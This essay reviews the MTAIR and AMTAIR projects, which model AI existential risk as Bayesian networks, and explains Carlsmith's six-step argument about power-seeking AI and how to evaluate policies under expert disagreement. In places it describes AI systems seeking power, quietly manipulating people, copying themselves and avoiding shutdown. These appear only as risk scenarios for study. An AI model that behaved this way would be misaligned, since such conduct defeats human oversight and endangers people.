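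None of this strictly requires decision nodes. Wiegmann (2005) worked on Bayesian networks for NASA's aviation safety programme that used expert judgement to model the effects of specific interventions. The programme had already defined several products that might make flying safer, and NASA needed to estimate the safety benefit of each to decide where to invest. *Decision-Support Tools for National Policymakers* (Ford, 2022) describes a similar method that the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, was developing for competition with China. The method builds a network from experts' judgements and uses it to test possible courses of action. In both projects the analysts had particular actions to evaluate, while the MTAIR team started from disputes about AI risk.

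### The planned Monte Carlo analysis

The team did intend to analyse policies. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, includes their drawing of the planned quantitative model. In the drawing, hypotheses and disputed claims feed into research agendas and a box for meta-uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how far to trust the model and its inputs. These lead to the catastrophe scenarios. A panel beside it lists uses for the results, including the effects of investment, what-if questions and sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the answer changes when an input changes.

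A user comparing two research budgets would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose whose estimates to use: the user's own, those of a subset of the experts, or a weighted average.
2. Set the first budget and run the simulation.
3. Set the second budget, run the simulation again, and compare how often catastrophe occurs.

Entering personal estimates can show that a disagreement doesn't affect the choice. In the funding example, suppose a user puts the probability of short timelines at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The risk is then 0.34 with high funding and 0.44 with low funding. This is a higher risk than before, but the grant still lowers it by 0.10, so two people who disagree about timelines could agree on the grant.

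Detecting small effects would take many runs. With 1,000 separate runs for each budget and a risk of about 30 per cent, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two results by about two percentage points. The research grant in the earlier worked example lowered the total risk by only 0.7 points, so the noise would hide its effect. The user would need about 35,000 runs for each budget before the effect was twice the typical error. The user could reduce the number of runs by running each simulated world twice with the same random draws, changing only the budget.

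Averaging the experts' estimates before running the model could also distort the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent conditions. One expert gives each condition a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. Their estimates imply risks of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. If the software averages their inputs first, each condition gets a probability of 0.5 and the risk is 0.25. Running the model separately for each expert avoids this problem and keeps their disagreement visible.

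### AMTAIR: extracting the models from texts

In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to do much of the work that the MTAIR team did by hand. The prototype, AMTAIR, turns a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network meant for assessing policies.

The prototype works in two main stages. First, a language model lists the claims in the text and how they influence each other. The software then writes a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model looks for the answers in the text, converting words such as "likely" into numbers. A node with three true-or-false inputs needs eight probabilities, one for each combination. Few texts give them all, so the design fills the gaps with the values that assume the least. A person can check the structure before the numbers go in, and then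 explore the finished network as an interactive diagram.

AMTAIR's arrows are supposed to represent causes, which partly closes MTAIR's gap. But they represent the causes that the text's author believes in, so a faithful extraction will reproduce any mistake the author makes about what causes what.

#### The certification example

The main demonstration used Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. The thesis gives the argument's six premises probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It gives an overall risk of about 5 per cent, but the six probabilities multiply to 6.4 per cent.

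The policy example is a law that requires developers to show that an AI system is aligned before they deploy it. According to *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, the law would lower the chance that a misaligned AI system is deployed from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe from about 5 to about 1.2 per cent.

The chapter presents this example as a way someone might evaluate certification, and lists the types of intervention that "an ideal implementation" would support. It reports no output from running the policy through the network, so it would be too strong to call the example a test of the policy. Simple proportion gives a similar answer. If the risk falls in line with the chance of deployment, it drops from 5 per cent to between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. The example also covers only one option and gives no cost. The benefit would be smaller if, for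 instance, certification drove developers to countries without such a law.

#### Accuracy

*The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports a structural F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. Performance was about 20 per cent worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. The extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 per cent of cases.

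The appendix doesn't give the number of texts or probabilities these figures cover. The design chapter describes comprehensive validation as future work and discusses what an assessment "would likely reveal", so the figures are best read as rough indications.

Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree about what a text implies. Two people experienced in formal logic independently extracted networks by hand. They agreed on about 85 per cent of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by up to 30 percentage points. For one paper, they each needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes.

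An error of 0.15 can be large for a policy estimate. If the chance of deployment under certification is estimated at 0.15, an error of that size means it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, and the remaining risk, scaled in proportion, could be anywhere from 0 to 2.1 per cent. Errors also build up along a chain. Correcting the probabilities of all six of Carlsmith's premises would lower their product from 6.4 to 1.1 per cent if each were 0.15 too high, or raise it to about 22 per cent if each were 0.15 too low (with the second premise capped at 1). Errors would rarely all go the same way, but they could if a language model consistently assigned "likely" a higher number than the author meant.

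#### Limits

AMTAIR has trouble with links that an author leaves unstated. *Discussion*, the thesis's chapter on limitations, gives the example of a passage saying that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The system might extract these as separate claims and miss the connection. Such an omission can be serious in a policy model. If a text reports more catastrophes in high-funding worlds and assumes the reader knows about the timelines, a network with only funding and catastrophe would wrongly make funding look harmful, as in the earlier example.

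Hidden common causes are a related problem. For example, a research culture that affects both AI capabilities and safety spending makes the two move together, and a network that treats them as independent will produce a wrong estimate of the combined risk. Meyer suggests adding such causes as nodes, or calculating the best and worst cases when nobody knows how strong the connection is.

The thesis recommends caution in using AMTAIR without human review, for real-time decisions, or on politically contentious texts, which probably include many arguments about AI policy. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system fail, was proposed but not carried out. In his *Conclusion*, Meyer calls the validation preliminary and the integration with governance "more theoretical than practical".

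### Policies that hold up across models

If extracting a model takes minutes, an analyst can build one for each of several experts and try the same policy in all of them. Meyer proposes this to find policies that work under different views of the risk. If a policy helps in one expert's model and does harm in another's, the experts' disagreement matters for the decision.

Methods of this kind are useful under deep uncertainty, when people can't confidently list the possible futures or agree on their probabilities. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in every plausible model, even if it isn't the best in any of them. One common measure is regret, the gap between a policy's result in a model and the best result that any option achieves in that model. In this invented example, the first three columns of figures give the percentage risk of catastrophe:

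| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 24 | 16 | 10 | 16.7 | 16 |
| Safety certification | 16 | 15 | 12 | 14.3 | 8 |
| Temporary halt | 8 | 10 | 24 | 14.0 | 14 |

In model C, a halt more than doubles the risk because it lets less careful developers catch up. A halt still has the lowest average risk when the models are weighted equally, but its lead over certification is tiny and disappears if model C gets a weight of 36 per cent and the other two share the rest. Nobody could defend a choice between 33 and 36 per cent with much confidence. Certification has the lowest maximum regret (8 points), which doesn't depend on the weights.

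In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economist Manski describes the general trade-off as the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions give more powerful but less credible conclusions. A precise weight for each model is a strong assumption. An analyst who doesn't assign precise weights can say less about the overall risk, but more people may accept the conclusions.

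This approach also has practical support. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, which draws on more than fifty years of experience, recommends building a model that includes everyone's concerns, even if some people reject its initial results. The group then tests how much their differing judgements affect the outcome, and may be able to agree on what to do next without agreeing on many of the inputs.

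Robust methods still depend on which models the analyst includes. Without model C, the halt has the lowest risk in both remaining models, so it is clearly the best choice. Someone who favours certification would have to argue that model C is plausible enough to keep. A far-fetched model can also have too much influence, since a single bad result can rule out an otherwise excellent policy.

Meyer's thesis suggests that policymakers facing deep uncertainty should keep their options open, spread their efforts over several approaches, watch for signs that their models are wrong, and set up institutions that can change course. Following these rules doesn't require a full table of results. The rules about options and institutions favour a temporary measure over a permanent one when the two do about equally well.

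MTAIR's design had much in common with this approach. The team represented disputes explicitly and planned to let users run the model with a chosen set of experts or with their own views. They also expected some users to reject the model's outputs, and suggested that the figures could still be used in other decision methods. But the main planned outputs were probabilities, and a weighted average of the experts would have hidden the disagreements that a robust method needs.

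The team's diagram also had only one structure at a time, although some disputes were about the structure itself. In the dispute over highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), for example, each account of the research's value puts it in a different place in the diagram. A robust analysis would test the same grant in a separate version of the diagram for each account. Someone would still have to specify the grant's cost and which quantities it changes in each version.

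## Could the project's 2023 numerical model evaluate an intervention?

The model could evaluate an intervention only in a limited way. A user could lower one of its six main probabilities and see the resulting risk of catastrophe. But the project's walkthrough of the model shows no input for a policy, so the user had to decide outside the model which probability a policy would change and by how much.

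*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents the model as MTAIR work that builds on the 2021 map. The model's central calculation comes from a six-step argument by Joseph Carlsmith of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. The model runs in a web browser and has about 150 nodes of all kinds, which Analytica calls "objects". Its main inputs include no counterpart to the 2021 map's modules on hardware, takeoff and safety agendas.

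### Carlsmith's six propositions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from people and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns "APS systems". They have *advanced* capabilities, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make *plans*, and they are *strategically aware*, meaning they understand what gaining power would let them do. In his argument, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways people did not intend.

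Each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true:

| Proposition (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 13.5% |
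| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Meyer's thesis gives different probabilities for the six premises, which probably explains why their product does not match the total it reports.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

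He explicitly set aside the question of which interventions could lower the risk and how they compare, so using his six steps to judge policies goes beyond what he used them for.

### What the Analytica model added

The front page of the model has a slider for each proposition. Users choose a time frame, enter their own estimates and see the estimates multiplied together. They can also load the estimates of researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report.

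Martin and colleagues give 9.15 per cent as the median among the reviewers. This figure seems to be the product of the median answers to each question. Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities, and the median of their individual products is only about 3.5 per cent. Some reviewers did not accept the six-step breakdown, so the model has no result for them.

The second addition is a set of "outside views". Carlsmith's argument takes an inside view, which breaks the question into steps and estimates each one. An outside view compares the question with similar cases. The article discusses five comparisons:

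- intelligent species displacing others;
- past predictions of existential catastrophe;
- claims that the present century is the most important in history;
- the record of long-range forecasting without feedback;
- predictions that a new technology would transform society.

Some of these considerations appear in the diagram only as notes, with dashed arrows that play no part in the calculation. Users read the notes, judge how much risk they imply, and enter a number. They then choose how much weight to give the outside view compared with Carlsmith's argument. Suppose the six steps give 5.1 per cent, the outside view gives 1 per cent, and the user gives the six steps three times as much weight. A weighted average is then about 4.1 per cent.

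The third addition is meta-uncertainty, which lets users replace each single probability estimate with a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. The model uses a logit-normal distribution, a bell curve on the scale of log odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. With the reviewers' median estimates and spread, about 10 per cent of experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent, and about 5 per cent above 27 per cent.

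### Why more uncertainty seemed to lower the risk

When Martin and colleagues widened the distributions around Carlsmith's estimates, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. They explain why this fall does not mean that being less sure of the estimates makes people safer.

A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose that a catastrophe needs two conditions, and someone gives each a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.25. Now suppose that the person is unsure of both estimates, and that each could equally well be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. There are four equally likely results:

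| First condition | Second condition | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The median is now 0.09, but the mean is still 0.25. Multiplication produces many small results and a few large ones, and the large ones hold up the mean. The general rule is:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the mean, and cov, the covariance, measures how much the two estimates rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product equals the product of the means however wide the distributions are. The mean still fell very slightly in the 2023 model because the authors held each input's median constant instead of its mean.

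The model treats the six estimates as independent, although the authors think they probably aren't. If the two estimates in the example rose and fell together, like those of the two experts in the previous section, the mean risk would be 0.41. The covariance accounts for the extra 0.16. So if people who are pessimistic about alignment also tend to be pessimistic about humanity's response, the model's mean is too low.

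The illusion can make uncertainty seem to lower or raise the risk, depending on how the modeller words the question. If survival, instead of catastrophe, needs the two conditions, estimates of exactly 0.5 give a 0.75 risk of catastrophe. With the wider estimates, the mean is still 0.75 but the median rises to 0.91, so uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. Some researchers think that survival requires several things to go right. The authors would prefer to compare both kinds of model, but in 2023 they had built only the one based on Carlsmith.

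For a decision based on expected value, the mean is the right figure. A policy that halves the risk in every row of the table reduces it by 0.005, 0.045, 0.045 or 0.405. The average reduction is 0.125, half the mean risk. A funder who started from the median would estimate the reduction at only 0.045. The error would be proportionally larger with the article's own figures, because halving the mean of 5 per cent removes 2.5 percentage points, whereas halving the median of 0.75 per cent removes less than 0.4.

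The median, or another point in the distribution, matters when the question is about that point. The authors draw a comparison with a well-known argument about why people have not detected alien civilisations. That argument concerns the probability that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, which wider uncertainty does raise. The spread of expert opinion could similarly have a direct effect on a policy decision, for example if a government would act only when at least a tenth of experts put the risk above 15 per cent.

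It is still unclear where a trustworthy mean would come from. Martin and colleagues concede that experts disagree so much that any expected utility calculated from their combined estimates would be hard to defend. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, as its title indicates. Meta-uncertainty does not answer that objection, because the distributions come from the same experts' guesses, but it does show a user how much new information might change the result.

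### Where a policy could act

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists "estimating the value of mitigation policies" among the advantages of working with models. Its main precedent is a model used in a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. According to the paper, that model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan after decades of deadlock, and California wrote the plan into law. The model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. The tour of the AI model includes many assumptions, but its only outcome is the probability of catastrophe, and it has no options to choose from.

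The model's inner diagram, reproduced in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, has a similar layout. Premises feed a chain of probabilities, with outside-view arguments on one side and the weighting on the other. The model's 150 objects could include a policy input, but a tour written to show what the model can do would probably have mentioned it. Analytica's case study says the second phase of MTAIR aimed to quantify the effects of interventions as well as the risks, but the 2023 model quantified only the risks.

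A user can still test a policy by hand, starting by deciding which propositions it affects. Carlsmith's comments on his estimates help with this. Under proposition 3, he expects regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. Under proposition 4, he mentions regulation again, along with responses to earlier, smaller accidents, but he is pessimistic about international coordination, which he compares with climate change. Proposition 5 depends partly on whether the world "gets its act together" after a disaster, so emergency planning would belong there. Limits on computing power, which he does not discuss in these comments, might lower the probability of proposition 1.

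Carlsmith's estimates already account for some of these policies. His 40 per cent for proposition 3 allows for the regulation he expects, so a user who lowers it to represent an ordinary liability law may count that law twice. To avoid this, the user would need to know what Carlsmith assumed about the law, and he did not publish a separate figure for it.

The next step is to change the slider, and here the model gives no help in ranking the levers. The result is a simple product, so halving any of the six probabilities halves the risk, from 5.1 to 2.6 per cent. It makes no difference whether the policy halves the difficulty of alignment or the chance that a disaster spreads. The ranking depends entirely on the sizes of the effects that the user enters, as these invented figures illustrate:

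| Policy | Change | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.1% |
| Licensing law | Proposition 4 falls from 65% to 52% | 4.1% |
| Emergency plan, optimistic estimate | Proposition 5 falls from 40% to 30% | 3.9% |
| Emergency plan, cautious estimate | Proposition 5 falls from 40% to 36% | 4.6% |

The emergency plan is better than the law on the first estimate and worse on the second. The model provides no way to tell which estimate is right.

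How policies compare also depends on how the user expresses their effects. If every policy lowers the probability of one proposition by ten percentage points, the policies that act on the least likely propositions will look best. Lowering proposition 3 from 40 to 30 per cent removes a quarter of the risk, but lowering proposition 2 from 80 to 70 per cent removes only an eighth. An analyst who asked experts for effects in percentage points could therefore favour some levers unintentionally.

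If each policy cuts the probability of the proposition it targets by a fixed fraction, people with very different views of the risk will rank the policies in the same order. They may still disagree about whether any policy is worth its cost. Halving one factor lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points for someone who accepts the 9.15 per cent figure, but by less than 0.2 points for the article's sample user, whose estimates give a risk of 0.37 per cent.

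Giving weight to an outside view makes every policy look less valuable. In the earlier example, halving a factor lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points when only the six steps count. The reduction falls to 1.9 points if the six steps get three times the weight of a 1 per cent outside view, and to 1.3 points if the two get equal weight. This discount is reasonable if the outside view represents the chance that the whole argument is wrong, since a policy aimed at one of its steps would then do little. It is too large if the policy would also reduce dangers that the six steps omit.

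#### Effects on later steps

Each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true, so changing one may require new estimates for those that follow. Suppose a licensing law stops careful developers from deploying doubtful systems, but reckless developers still deploy them. The probability of proposition 4 falls from 65 to 52 per cent. But the remaining disasters involve reckless developers and are harder to contain, so proposition 5's probability rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The product of all the probabilities is still 5.1 per cent, so the law has not reduced the overall risk. A user who moved only the slider for proposition 4 would wrongly conclude that the law had cut the risk by about one percentage point.

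In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the ways humanity might survive, each of which works as a layer of protection. *What are the odds?*, Grossi's 2025 commentary on their article, argues that someone with no reason to favour any particular estimate should put the risk higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. To take an extreme case, if four layers each have an even chance of failing, all four fail together 6.25 per cent of the time when they are independent, but 50 per cent when one cause brings them all down. A policy that made the layers less dependent on each other could therefore do more good than one that strengthened a single layer, but the 2023 model has no slider for the dependence between layers.

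### Objections from a workshop

The comments under the article include notes from a workshop on the model. The participants were fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Several of their objections are relevant to how well the model can represent a policy.

They suggested splitting proposition 3 into the chance that someone builds a misaligned APS system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also wanted the model to show more clearly how detecting misalignment would affect deployment. At present, a research grant that makes alignment easier and an audit that exposes a dangerous system could both be represented as changes to the same slider, even though the grant helps only if developers adopt the new method and the audit helps only if somebody acts on the result.

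Another objection was that aligned and misaligned systems may exist at the same time. Proposition 3 can be true while a few careful projects succeed in building aligned systems, which might help to defend against the others. To estimate proposition 4, a user therefore has to average over several kinds of world. With invented numbers:

| World | Probability | Chance of enormous damage |
|---|---|---|
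| Aligned systems are already helping with defence | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No aligned systems, but strong responses to earlier accidents | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Takeoff too fast for any response | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow takeoff in which every system is misaligned | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.65, Carlsmith's own figure. A policy that helped careful developers stay ahead might move a probability of 0.1 from the last world to the first, which would lower the probability of proposition 4 to 0.60. The user would have to do this calculation separately and enter only the result, a gap the 2021 map also had.

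The participants found the threshold of $1 trillion in damage awkward too. Misaligned systems might gain power quietly, by manipulating people or through economic pressure, and do little visible damage until it was too late. It was unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the total. If it did, expensive precautions could by definition make proposition 4 more likely to come true.

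The fellows also pointed out that the model covers only systems that seek power. It leaves out structural risks, in which rapid technological or social change leads to a catastrophe that no single system or person causes. In this respect the numerical model is narrower than the 2021 map, which included *Extreme Moloch*, a catastrophe caused by competition even when AI does what people ask. A treaty that eased such competition would affect the 2023 model's output only through its effect on the six propositions.

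The participants thought that the six-step form biased the overall estimate towards optimism, but that simply replacing it with a pessimistic form would be no better. They recommended weighting the outside view and the six steps equally, which would give the outside view more influence than the model's default setting does.

The published replies to the workshop notes dealt only with the definition of APS systems. The notes said that forecasters understood APS less well than artificial general intelligence (AGI), so existing AGI forecasts were a poor guide to proposition 1. One commenter disagreed, calling AGI the worse term because a system can be general without being dangerous, and gave GPT-4 as an example. The commenter accepted that APS was still vague, but thought it closer to what matters for existential risk. A further comment explained that the notes had meant AGI as particular public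 forecasts define it. The dispute matters for a policy meant to delay dangerous systems because the user needs a date or probability for those systems.

Commenters also disagreed about what kind of model would be useful. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and one commenter thought MTAIR might qualify. Another replied that an economist would instead want a model that derives the behaviour of AI laboratories, AI systems, and perhaps regulators and thieves from their incentives. The first commenter doubted that such models suit political questions. To judge the risk of a war over Taiwan, for example, he would rather consult experts and run war games.

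The model of incentives that the economist requested would be useful for policy analysis because it could estimate how developers would respond to a licensing law, including whether some would move abroad or deploy in secret. Users of the 2023 model have to supply the law's effect size themselves, and developers' response is a large part of it. War games and expert judgement could also provide an estimate if they addressed a specific law.

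## Why was the policy analysis not finished?

Neither the team nor Lumina appears to have publicly explained how the second, quantitative part of MTAIR ended. The team described several obstacles in 2021. Work on the numbers had barely started, experts disputed the terms that any question would have to use, and the team had tried its new methods of questioning experts only on its own members. Limited funding and a small staff may also have contributed, but this is an inference.

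### The state of the work in 2021

When the posts appeared, quantification was "still largely in the planning phase". The map's theories of change were also unclear, and its arrows did not necessarily represent causes. Experts asked to estimate the effect of a grant would have been answering questions about boxes whose meaning was not yet settled.

When people agree on the structure of a problem, the modeller usually draws a diagram and corrects it using experts' feedback. The experts then give a probability distribution for each node, the modeller perhaps averages their answers, and the software runs the simulation. The team did not think this would be enough for AI risk. Forecasting projects often ask concrete questions whose answers become known fairly soon, or ask people to choose among outcomes they understand well. Few questions in the MTAIR model are like that, and some rest on assumptions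 that part of the field rejects.

The team also separated disagreements about numbers from disagreements about what the world is like. One person might give superintelligent AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, while another is 90 per cent sure it won't arrive before 2050. Averaging their views would at least answer a question they share. But if one person expects AI to be aligned by default and another thinks hardly any possible AI systems are aligned, they may need different diagrams. The team therefore wanted to understand the disputes before asking for probabilities, and did not intend to produce a "correct" answer to a question with disputed premises.

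Even simple questions were hard to ask because of vocabulary. Asking when HLMI will arrive is little use if respondents understand the term differently or reject it. The team's other example was whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. One researcher might count any system that does some internal search and answer 90 per cent, while another might count only systems with an explicit objective of their own and answer 20 per cent. The average, 55 per cent, would not be a valid estimate under either definition, but a simulation would still use it to calculate the risk of catastrophe.

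### Pile sorting

To find out how experts understood the terms, David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble worked on new elicitation methods. The one that the team described in detail was pile sorting, which they adapted from sociology and anthropology. A session went roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer gives the participant a set of cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety, and asks for groupings that help to show what the terms mean.
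2. The participant moves the cards around while talking through the reasons and any doubts. Participants can add cards for missing terms, and can duplicate a card that belongs in several groups.
3. The interviewer asks how the participant understands particular terms, why certain cards are together, how the groups relate, and whether other people would agree.
4. The team keeps the final arrangement, along with notes on the main questions and uncertainties.
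5. The team compares the results from different experts and looks for conflicting ways of understanding the subject.

For instance, one expert might put "corrigibility" beside "transparency", as two aids to human oversight. Another might put it beside "inner alignment", as a property that training has to produce. If both then estimated the chance that corrigibility research succeeds, they could be estimating different things. Comparing how they arranged the cards would reveal this before anyone gave an estimate.

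Showing experts the finished MTAIR diagram and asking for corrections would have been quicker, but the experts would have had to start from the team's categories. Pile sorting lets people discuss the terms without an imposed structure. However, it yields no probabilities, so the team would have needed to ask the experts further questions even after a successful round.

In 2021 the team was still testing these methods internally and had not used them with outside experts. It was also preparing a review of earlier elicitation projects and considering other exercises alongside the card sort. Running any of this depended on a favourable response to the posts. Manheim invited collaborators in his introduction to the series, and the team had approached some directly.

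### Problems without a solution

The team had not settled who counts as an expert. For disputes about definitions, the experts are probably in AI safety and closely related fields. Other questions might need machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists, and the team expected different fields to give different answers. Restricting a question to people who know the jargon can also bias the result, because researchers who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisation may be unable to answer a question about it, and most answers would then come from those who are worried.

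Expertise in a subject is also different from skill at forecasting. The team thought specialists might be most useful for proposing ways to think about a problem, while generalist forecasters might be better at assigning probabilities. They hoped to combine the two groups later. They also wanted to give particular weight to leading researchers, whose time is the hardest to get.

The card sorts were also hard to summarise. Existing methods of analysis suit clearer questions and simpler sorting, and the team knew no good way to present the results except through long qualitative discussion. Participants could add and duplicate cards, so two final arrangements might not contain the same items. It's hard to see how the team would have turned a dozen arrangements into changes to one diagram.

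The team also had to work out how to represent disagreement and doubt. Experts would have to give both an estimate and their confidence in it, and some answers would depend on other parts of the model. For example, an expert might expect one rate of hardware progress if AI speeds up the economy before HLMI arrives, and a different rate if it doesn't. That answer would add two distributions to the model and a new arrow from economic growth to hardware. The team considered several mathematical formats, including ranges of probabilities and distributions over probabilities, and leaned towards distributions because they were simpler to use for decisions.

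The planned meta-uncertainties included the poor record of long-term forecasting, flaws in the elicitation, errors in the model's structure, badly chosen comparison cases, cognitive biases, and possibilities nobody had thought of. A user who doubted long-term forecasting could give the model's conclusions less weight. But someone still had to decide how much less, and that judgment is no easier to get from experts than their views on HLMI.

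### Money, people and software

After the Applied Physics Laboratory's one year of funding ended, most of the outside members continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for Daniel Eth's time, and Aryeh Englander had a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Analytica's case study credits seven people with the qualitative analysis, of whom only Englander was from the original laboratory team.

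Collecting the numbers would have been a large job for a group of that size. In a hypothetical model with 100 true-or-false nodes, each with two inputs, every node needs four probabilities, one for each combination of inputs, so each expert has to supply 400. Assuming three minutes per probability, that takes 20 hours per expert, or 400 hours for twenty experts, not counting time to discuss disagreements or revise the diagram. The team could have reduced the work by asking only about the nodes that affect the result, but it would have needed provisional numbers to identify them.

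The software was a smaller obstacle. Outsiders needed a paid licence to edit the full model, and the team called the licence expensive. The free edition of Analytica limits the models that people can build to about 100 variables and other objects. A volunteer using it could enter new probabilities but could not easily add a policy and connect it to the rest of the diagram. The team offered workarounds for people who wanted to edit individual parts. Licences are unlikely to have delayed the main contributors once executives from Lumina, which makes Analytica, had joined the quantitative work.

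Valentin Meyer's thesis suggests a different emphasis, on the labour involved. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, he uses MTAIR's limitations to argue for automating this kind of modelling. Labour is a plausible explanation for the unfinished work, but Meyer was an outsider and had a reason to stress it, because his own project offered a remedy. Automation would also not have settled the disputes over terms, since software can extract an author's probability for "mesa-optimisation" in minutes without establishing that the next author means the same thing by it.

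### What became of the second phase

Little was published about the project after 2021. The abstract of the June 2022 report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, mentions engagement with experts but no estimates collected from them. Analytica's undated account describes the second phase as "now underway". It does not name any of the three people who developed the elicitation methods among those continuing the work, but its list is incomplete.

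The 2023 numerical model came out of this phase. It used Carlsmith's structure and his reviewers' existing estimates instead of the planned elicitation, so the team did not have to attach numbers to its own map.

By then the plan had changed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes merging many arguments into one coherent model as extremely difficult because they often rest on incompatible concepts. Martin, Chrisman and Englander wanted instead to build several detailed models, some of them conflicting, and treat each as a competing expert. They sketched two successors to the Carlsmith model. One would start from the conditions for avoiding a catastrophe, and the other would reduce Carlsmith's six steps to three: when advanced AI arrives, how hard it is to align, and how likely a misaligned system is to take over. Neither appears in the published model, and the article ends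 by inviting others to take up the approach.

The terminology was also still unsettled. The workshop notes under the article record a dispute over the overlapping terms "transformative AI", "artificial general intelligence" and Carlsmith's "APS systems". One researcher has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before general intelligence, while another places them between the two. Participants also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda.

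Sammy Martin, who helped build the MTAIR model, now describes himself on his forum profile as "formerly of the MTAIR project", but gives no reason for the change. He later worked on AI governance, and in a discussion of a 2024 analysis he compared three strategies: a moratorium, cooperative development, and a push by one government-supervised project to stay ahead. The analysis went scenario by scenario, identifying the best strategy if the timeline and the difficulty of alignment are known. Martin accepted that using full probability distributions for both would probably favour a moratorium more strongly, especially with a substantial chance of short timelines or hard alignment. A finished MTAIR model could have supplied those distributions.

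### Was the map worth more than the numbers?

The team said the conceptual model might be more valuable than any estimates. It also said people might learn little from the conceptual elicitation, and hoped advisers and potential users would help settle the question. Later research gives some support to both possibilities.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two specialists. The other eleven, who were concerned about the risk, were all specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by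 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10 per cent among the sceptics and 25 per cent among the concerned. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. This is a reason not to expect too much from a map. Pile sorting might have ensured that everyone was answering the same question, but their answers could still have been more than a hundredfold apart.

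With a gap of that size, a combined estimate depends mostly on the choice of experts. The average of the two groups' final medians is about 10 per cent if they count equally, but about 2 per cent if the concerned group gets a tenth of the weight. A policy that halves the risk would then cut it by either five percentage points or one. If the policy's cost is justified only by a cut of at least two points, whether to adopt it depends on the weighting. The model's policy conclusions would therefore have depended on who counts as an expert, which the team had not settled.

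Waiting for evidence would not necessarily have helped either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics. The concerned participants also cared more about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A funder who paid to settle one group's leading question might therefore not change the other group's views.

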